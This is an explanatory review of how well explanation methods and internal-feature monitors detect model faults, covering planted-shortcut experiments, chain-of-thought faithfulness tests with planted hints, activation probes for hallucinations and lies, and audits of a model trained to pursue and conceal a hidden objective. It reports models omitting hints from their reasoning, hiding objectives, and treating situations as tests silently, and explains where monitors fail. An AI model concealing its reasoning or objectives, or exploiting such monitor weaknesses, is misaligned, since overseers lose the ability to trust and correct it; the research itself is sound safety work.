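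Suppose a pneumonia score depends only on the brightness t of a metal tag and the brightness s of a patch of lung, with F(t, s) = 2t − t² + 0.4s. Both brightnesses are 1 on the film and 0 in the baseline. The score's slope is 2 − 2t for the tag and 0.4 for the lung. On the film these slopes are 0 and 0.4, so a gradient map would not highlight the tag. Integrated gradients instead follows the slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the film, where t = α and α runs from 0 to 1. It gives the tag ∫(2 − 2α)dα = 1 and the lung 0.4, which add up to 1.4, the difference between F(1, 1) and F(0, 0). Blacking out the tag would lower the score by 1, as the attribution suggests, but the theorems on attribution show that such inferences can fail in more complicated models.

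Concept activation methods test a concept that the user supplies, such as tags in pictures. The user collects pictures with and without tags and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations h in one layer. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points towards the activations of pictures with tags. The product ∇F(h) · v shows whether moving the activations in that direction raises the model's score F for, say, pneumonia. The best-known version is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

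Training-example ranking looks for the training pictures that most affected an answer. One common method, influence functions, estimates how the loss ℓ on a test picture x_t would change if a training picture x_i counted for more:

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the top-ranked pictures all have a tag in the corner, a user may suspect that the model relies on the tag.

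### Planting a fault

Nobody knows for certain which inputs an ordinary model relies on, so nobody can check whether a heat map of those inputs is right. Planting a fault makes the check possible, because testers then know what the heat map should show.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted an "MGH" hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children in one of five age groups and trained networks to tell the groups apart. In other versions, they used a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They also planted these signals in knee X-rays, which the networks graded for arthritis, and in photographs of ten dog breeds.

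A network may ignore a planted signal, so the researchers measured how much each network relied on it. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the linked class, then added the signal. The spurious score is the fraction of these pictures that switched to the linked class, so if 180 of 200 switch, the score is 0.90. The researchers classified networks that scored above 0.85 as faulty, and those that scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class as sound.

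The researchers then compared heat maps using an index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They took three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a faulty network's map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares faulty and sound networks on pictures without the signal. A high score is bad, because someone who saw only such pictures would notice nothing odd.
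- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks on pictures with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the sound network's map looks like the faulty one's.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
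| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was present, but none showed when a network relied on the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that ignored it. On dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal tag-only map slightly better for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71).

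Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of a tag that nobody suspects, but their cause-for-concern scores are weak evidence for this. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, meaning the faulty and sound networks' maps looked different even without the tag. That difference might still be useless in practice, because an engineer with one network has no sound version to compare it with, and two sound networks could differ just as much.

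The similarity index is also hard to interpret. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tried the same measures on artificial heat maps for a simple task with drawn shapes. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, nearly as high as the 1.000 for perfect maps.

The other two kinds of explanation also depended on researchers already suspecting the fault. Concept activation revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied these as concepts, though it struggled with the blur even then. When they supplied only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, their tests found no difference between faulty and sound networks. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. Training-example ranking brought up more pictures with the planted signal when the network was faulty, but only if the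 test picture had the signal too.

### Two hundred reviewers

The same paper reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other group. The table gives the median ratings.

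| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led people to reject the faulty model when they had not been warned. After a warning, only concept activation brought the median rating below the midpoint of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judge the methods ineffective for detecting unknown signals.

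That verdict is slightly harsher than the results support. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two equally. These explanations therefore raised some doubt, but a median rating of 3 would not keep a faulty model out of use. Training examples did not help, because they lowered the unwarned group's ratings of both sound and faulty models.

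### Highlights on harmless marks

A heat map might highlight a conspicuous mark even if the model does not rely on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

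Networks trained on the first set did rely on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar pictures, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer tracked the animal. The researchers applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, whichever set the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks, and a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also picked it out.

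Brightness was part of the cause. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding without changing the picture, so that dark pixels had high values, some methods rated the watermarked area as less important than the same area without the watermark. For integrated gradients, this may be because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zeros, pixels with higher values get more weight.

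These networks relied only partly on the watermark, since they could not have reached an AUROC of 0.79 without also using the animals. Heat maps might distinguish faulty networks from sound ones better when the reliance is as strong as Adebayo and colleagues required. But partial reliance is probably common in real models. In the invented hospital example, the heat map might have highlighted a shiny tag even if the model had ignored it.

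### Information that people cannot see

An explanation might contain evidence of a fault in a form that people don't recognize. Cardozo and colleagues tested this by replacing the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones to recognize simple drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested how well it could identify faulty networks among the remaining 60 from single explanations. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

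| Explanation | Two-dimensional shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified faulty networks at least 98% of the time, even from heat maps of pictures that had no planted signal and belonged to classes with no link to it. The researchers could see nothing unusual in these maps.

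This is evidence that heat maps can carry a trace of an unknown fault, but it does not provide a way to find one. The classifier needed examples from dozens of networks with the same planted signal, so the fault was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed it out. A harder test would train the classifier on planted squares and check whether it detects planted stripes. The classifier was also nearly perfect on unrelated pictures, so it may have detected some general effect of training on altered images, which might not appear in a network with a natural fault.

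Developers could also remove the evidence by training a network to produce sensible-looking heat maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted coloured patches, telltale backgrounds and colour casts in pictures of clothing. Penalizing heat maps that highlighted areas outside the clothing raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training pictures, for instance by adding versions with the background removed, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A sensible-looking heat map is therefore weaker evidence when the network was trained to produce it.

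### Heat maps and individual errors

Planted faults mostly test warnings about a model as a whole. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used real errors to look for warnings about individual cases. The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and tested them on X-rays from the same source, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false. The researchers measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a map that highlights other areas signals a mistake.

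This measure seldom separated true findings from false ones well. At the training hospital, its AUROCs were 0.484 and 0.524 for the two networks, compared with 0.646 and 0.660 for simple confidence, the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold. Its best AUROC was 0.618, for one network in Hanoi, where confidence reached 0.685. When the team combined the two signals using data from the training hospital, the heat maps never added more than 0.011 to the AUROC.

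For one network, heat maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the training hospital, after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct findings, so the detector that combined heat maps with confidence performed worse there than confidence alone. Labels from the new hospitals allowed heat maps to help somewhat with findings that the networks had missed, by up to 0.052.

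The measure is crude because a map can lie entirely within the chest and still highlight the wrong part of it. More fundamentally, Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks like the first one they tested, a common kind of heat map is just the class score spread over the picture, so it is not independent evidence about whether that score is right.

### Hints planted in prompts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test this reasoning with planted faults without retraining the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *CRoS* (2026) recommends using only wrong hints and questions that the model otherwise gets right, so that a switch is more likely to come from the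 hint. Open-ended questions also make it harder for the model to reach the hinted answer by luck.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit such hints more, the model still acknowledged them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

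Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. These figures depend heavily on which judge decides whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table compares two automated judges. One is Claude Sonnet 4, and the other is a system that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

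| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer that the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the hint that cites a professor's opinion. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. The choice of hint also affects the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its earlier result, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints.

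A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. It therefore acknowledged the hint in its answer about a third of the time, and in at least one of the two places 88% of the time.

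These rates measure sensitivity but not false alarms. A model that discussed every hint, including those it rejected, could score well without helping anyone tell which answers the hint had changed. Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning that omits the hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can be faithful. An account may leave out one influence and still describe the rest of the process correctly. That is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but someone looking for the fault would still miss it.

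Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, moved the test closer to how people use AI agents. They planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. They then asked for advice on matters like a county vote to resettle refugees. In all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning included an explicit intention to tailor the answer less often when the same text came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Such intentions also appeared less often when models had to infer the preference from raw material than when they could read it in a summary.

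When a model didn't mention the planted preference, the preference may sometimes have had no effect on its answer. Each preference had only two sides, and answers matched the planted preference 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition, so a model could have matched it by coincidence.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether a second model could detect the tailoring, using a measure that accounts for false alarms. GPT-5.6-Luna read the prompt, reasoning and answer, and reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.73. Most of this performance came from the prompt and the answer. Including the reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

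### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Someone who already suspects a fault can often test for it better by changing the suspected input and rerunning the model than by consulting an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues changed inputs in this way to decide which networks were faulty, and it worked for the blur as well. A user who suspects that a professor's remark swayed a language model can also delete the remark and ask again. Explanations are more useful for confirming a suspicion when the suspected signal is hard to add or remove.

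Explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects a fault, but a reviewer then has to find the signal by chance. If a tag appears on 1% of films, someone who inspects 50 random heat maps has a 61% chance of never seeing it, and would need to inspect about 300 to cut that chance to 5%. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that heat maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, but only after experts reviewed large sets by hand. Automatic searches can also miss shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats each one as a possible concept. It isolated the planted tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

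Several newer methods pool evidence across many cases, so they rely less on luck. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tabulates the average importance of each object or region, so a shortcut can stand out even if it moves between pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. Someone must still decide whether an important region is a legitimate clue.

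Another approach is to look for missing reliance on the proper evidence, which does not require naming the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how often a planted shortcut appeared in training and measured how much importance models gave to a fixed list of real concepts. Models that were less accurate on clean pictures also tended to give the real concepts less importance, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. These results compare models with one another, so an engineer with a single model may not know what level of importance is normal.

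For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) screens a list of candidate features using examples where the feature and the correct label disagree. For example, to test whether a film-review classifier treats the word "Oscar" as praise, it would check whether the classifier calls negative reviews containing the word positive more often than those in a control group without it. The method needs correct labels and enough counterexamples, and there are no counterexamples when a shortcut holds perfectly in the available data.

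Reasoning text is easier to search, because a second reader can look for bad steps without knowing what caused them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched for natural errors instead of planted ones. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions to 69 problems. It flagged all 13 solutions that people had confirmed contained a blatantly illogical step. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so only about a quarter of its flags were for confirmed errors.

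## Tests of monitors that read a model's internal features

A feature-level monitor turns a model's activations directly into a score while the model runs, whereas a person has to interpret a heat map or a written chain of reasoning to work out what has gone wrong. Some results are encouraging. One probe separated valid from invalid conclusions even though the small Qwen model it read had called them all valid. Other probes were better than agreement checks at catching errors that repeat across samples.

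Each of those probes learned from examples that someone had already marked right or wrong. The labels supply information that the model's answers do not reflect, so a probe can expose an error the model never reports. But the probe learns only what the labelled errors look like, so its usefulness in a blind spot depends on how closely the errors there resemble them.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

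At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, the activation vector h, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe has one weight for each entry, which together form a vector w, and a constant b. Its score is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, an engineer collects activations from answers labelled right or wrong, and a program adjusts w and b until the wrong answers tend to score high. The engineer then chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags any answer that scores above it.

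Suppose h has only three entries and training gives w = (0.8, −0.5, 1) and b = −1.6. For an answer with activations (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.6. Adding b gives 1.0, so the score is 0.73. An answer with activations (0.5, 1, 0.5) scores 0.23. A threshold of 0.5 flags the first answer and passes the second.

Suppose that a kind of error missing from the training examples shifts the activations by (5, 8, 0). This large shift adds 4 − 4 = 0 to the weighted sum, so the second answer would still score 0.23 and pass. A harmless change of subject that shifted the same answer by (2, 0, 0) would raise its score to 0.60 and cause a false alarm.

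A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. It converts h into a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes active features, so most features are zero on any given token. A person or another language model then reads the passages that most activate a feature and describes what the feature responds to. An engineer can use a single feature as a detector, or train a probe on f instead of h.

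### Flagging invented names as a model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. For labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each item and counted it as made up if the search did not support it. These labels were noisy. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling method caught 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items.

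The probe scores every token, and an item's score is its highest token score, because the error in a phrase like "born in 2002" may lie only in the last digits. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's activations to make errors easier to detect. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. The baseline is the best of three uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy.

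| Test | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, new to the probe | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions, new to the probe | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe's lead did not hold on every task with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored slightly below token entropy on trivia (0.918 versus 0.938) and semantic entropy on maths (0.845 versus 0.852).

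The maths result is the most encouraging one for detecting blind spots. The probes were trained without any labelled maths errors, yet they usually ranked wrong solutions above right ones, so maths errors must share something in the activations with the errors the probes were trained on. Transfer was weaker from short answers to long ones than in the other direction. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, while probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than those trained on trivia.

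At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers. If one item in ten were invented, the probe would correctly flag 72 of every 1,000 items and wrongly flag 90, so 44% of its flags would be correct. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Reducing wrong answers by a meaningful amount eliminated about half of the right ones, and they judge the method too unreliable for production. It is also unclear what the probe should flag when the error is in how real things are related, as when a model credits a real scientist with a real prize that someone else won.

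### Errors made with full confidence

Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest for output-based checks to catch. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested probes on these errors using FinQA, whose questions require a calculation from a company's financial filings. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions each. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it, and 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

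The probe took activations from a layer two thirds of the way through the network and averaged them over the answer's tokens. A second probe read the activations just before the model began its answer. Wang compared both probes with token probabilities, with P(True) (the model's own true-or-false assessment), and with a trained combination of those scores. The table gives AUROCs for confident answers only.

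| Model | Best single output score | Combined output scores | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

So the activations carried information about confident errors that was missing from the output scores. This advantage was greatest for sign errors and for calculations in which the model had read the right figures but reached a wrong result.

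The probe is better for ranking answers for review than as an alarm. Of the 5% of Qwen's confident answers that it rated most suspicious, 79% were wrong, but this group included only 17% of the confident errors. A reviewer with time to check 20% of all answers would catch 26% to 40% of the confident errors, depending on the model, compared with 20% from checking at random.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found much smaller benefits. Adding activations to all the output-side information the researchers could get raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. The two findings can both hold, because an average over all answers includes many errors that the output already reveals. Wang's own figures fit this explanation. Over all FinQA answers, adding the probe to the output scores raised the AUROC by 0.089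 for Qwen, where confident errors made up about 63% of all errors, and by 0.043 for Llama, where they made up about 12%.

### When the errors change

Wang's probes did not transfer to TAT-QA, another set of questions about company reports. Training on one set and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe then usually performed worse than the output scores it was meant to improve on. The two tasks look much more alike than invented names and faulty algebra do. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers covering many subjects, so variety in the labelled errors may matter more than how similar two tasks look to a person.

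*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a more complete failure. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.943 in a setting with prepared pairs of right and wrong answers, but a direction learned from those pairs scored 0.477 on text that a model had generated itself. The best directions for the two kinds of text were almost perpendicular, as in the invented example where an error shifts the activations by (5, 8, 0) without changing the score.

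A detector can also appear to transfer when it has switched to a weaker signal. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The predictions tracked the models' real accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects they tracked how strongly a model favoured one answer over the rest. That signal generalizes well and is often useful, but it is also high when a model is confidently wrong.

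Some of the best published scores are weak evidence that monitors can detect failures from internal features, because of how researchers built the tests. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on questions from HaluEval, a popular benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) points out that ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's answer pairs and that test prompts often contain both answers. A simple comparison of the words in the two answers, with no access to any model, reached 0.98. This comparison uses the correct answer, which a monitor in use would lack, so it doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, but it makes a near-perfect score on HaluEval poor evidence that they relied on anything else.

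Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tried 22 detection methods on answers that models had written freely. On the HaluBench collection, two kinds of supervised probe scored about 0.91, while methods that used no labels did little better than guessing. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The RAGTruth result may partly reflect a shortage of examples. The researchers trained on 400 of their 500 responses, while one probe had 49,164 inputs. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used RAGTruth's own training and test splits and did detect hallucinations there. It cautions that both splits were labeled under the same rules, so a probe could have learned the annotators' habits.

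### Whether the model "knows"

A probe can predict a model's errors by detecting only how hard a question is, or what it is about, so its success doesn't show that the model has detected its own error. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 500 hard ones with 50% accuracy, and a probe detects only whether a question is easy or hard. The hard questions contain 250 of the 300 errors and 250 of the 700 right answers. If the probe flags every hard question, it has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 64%, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. That is about what Wang's probes achieved on confident answers, yet this probe provides no information about which of the hard questions the model got wrong.

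Wang's results suggest that much of the real signal is of this type. The probe that read activations before the answer existed did almost as well as the one that read the answer, and for Llama the difference was 0.002. The model might be anticipating a specific mistake, but a difficult question would produce the same result. Wang also trained a probe on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. This probe reached 0.625 over all answers in a pilot test, because even random activations preserve some surface features of the text. Wang therefore treats 0.63, not 0.5, as the level to beat.

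Another test is to read the activations of a model that did not write the text. *Grounding Probes* detected hallucinations by passing finished text through a separate "observer" model, and two of the models that wrote the text were closed systems whose activations outsiders could not inspect. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal AUROC when tested on text from another. These probes therefore detect something that is not private to the model that made the error, though it may still be knowledge. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text that larger models had written, as one would expect if a probe draws on what the model it reads has learned about the subject.

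Labels can also stand for something other than truth. Many lie-detection probes learn to separate a model told to be honest from one told to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished the two instructions. A high AUROC on this task may therefore mean only that the probe recognizes the instruction.

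Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role, and truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction. But removing the directions the probes read reduced the effect on the models' answers by at most 13%, so the answers mostly depended on something else.

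In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the material five models were reasoning from. Probes detected the errors with AUROCs above 0.98, but their scores did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. One automatic repair method triggered by the probe made correct solutions wrong nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones.

A reviewer who only wants a ranked list of suspicious answers doesn't need to know what a probe is reading, as long as the questions stay the same. It matters when the questions change, because a probe that had learned which topics are hard would not help on a topic where no one has yet measured the model's accuracy. Blind spots are often found in such topics.

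### Features found without labels

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around this dependence, since they find features before anyone has labelled an error. In an early success, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified features that were active when a model recognized an athlete or a film, and others that were active when it did not. Changing these features altered whether a chat model declined to answer, even though the autoencoder had been trained on a version of the model that had not yet learned to chat.

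An active "unknown entity" feature is a plausible sign that a model is inventing an answer, but a model can also be wrong about entities it recognizes. Hu and colleagues showed that a model can recognize two similar scientists and still attribute one's discovery to the other. The feature for a familiar name would then be active even though the answer was wrong.

In direct comparisons, autoencoder features have seldom beaten plain probes. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two detected harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse, and the team cut back its basic research on them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested conditions where plain probes struggle, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. Autoencoder features won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard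 methods did not consistently improve performance.

The result on spurious signals and bad data matters more for unknown faults. Sparse autoencoders at first looked good at exposing these problems, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods did about as well. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers repeatedly saw promising results disappear once they had looked hard enough for a strong alternative.

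Part of the problem may be that autoencoders miss most of a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Accurate reconstruction of a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned a feature that marks a given fault.

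### Reading single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons looked unreadable. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to unrelated things. Several groups disputed this in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

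Cammarata went further in October, estimating in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what qualifies as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study supporting the claim that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in Anthropic's research programme, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

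Even if each neuron is readable, a model uses too many for a person to watch as it runs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This result does not contradict the claim that a typical neuron has one job.

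The practical gain for monitoring so far is a detector that needs no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by reading their descriptions and the passages that activated them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Someone still had to decide to look for harmful text. In the invented hospital example, a readable neuron for metal tags would help only if somebody examined it and knew that tags have no bearing on pneumonia.

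Readable neurons could be more useful for checking probes. If a probe trained on neuron activations puts its largest weights on neurons that respond to accounting vocabulary, an engineer has reason to suspect that the probe is detecting the topic and will fail on others.

### Audits of planted objectives

Auditors need less precise help than a monitor gives, because they have time to follow up leads. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a fault that nobody had described to them. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the programs that score answers during training, including by exploiting supposed flaws in those programs. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective.

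Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the planted objective, using methods that included autoencoder features. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. Access clearly helped, but the result is weaker evidence for the autoencoder than it first appears, because searching the training data by meaning also proved effective. And since the teams examined only one model, which did have a planted objective, the exercise did not measure how often they would have reported one in a model without it.

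In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents given these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents with other tools, and could succeed without its training data. In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also pointed to cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these leads by other methods.

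Comparing two versions of a model also narrows the search. Shone and Dunlap matched each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. This method requires the earlier version, which a developer often has but an outside buyer usually does not.

Interest in these methods has grown partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations.

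There is not yet good evidence that such monitors could take over. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested methods for detecting lies, which should be easier to detect than honest errors because a lying model holds the information that contradicts its answer. They trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked from the models' written reasoning that they held them. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked on models that were only prompted to lie, and worked better on more capable models, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. A second model that read the written reasoning still did well, with an average of sensitivity and specificity of 0.82. The comparison partly favours this second model, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only models whose hidden beliefs showed in their reasoning.

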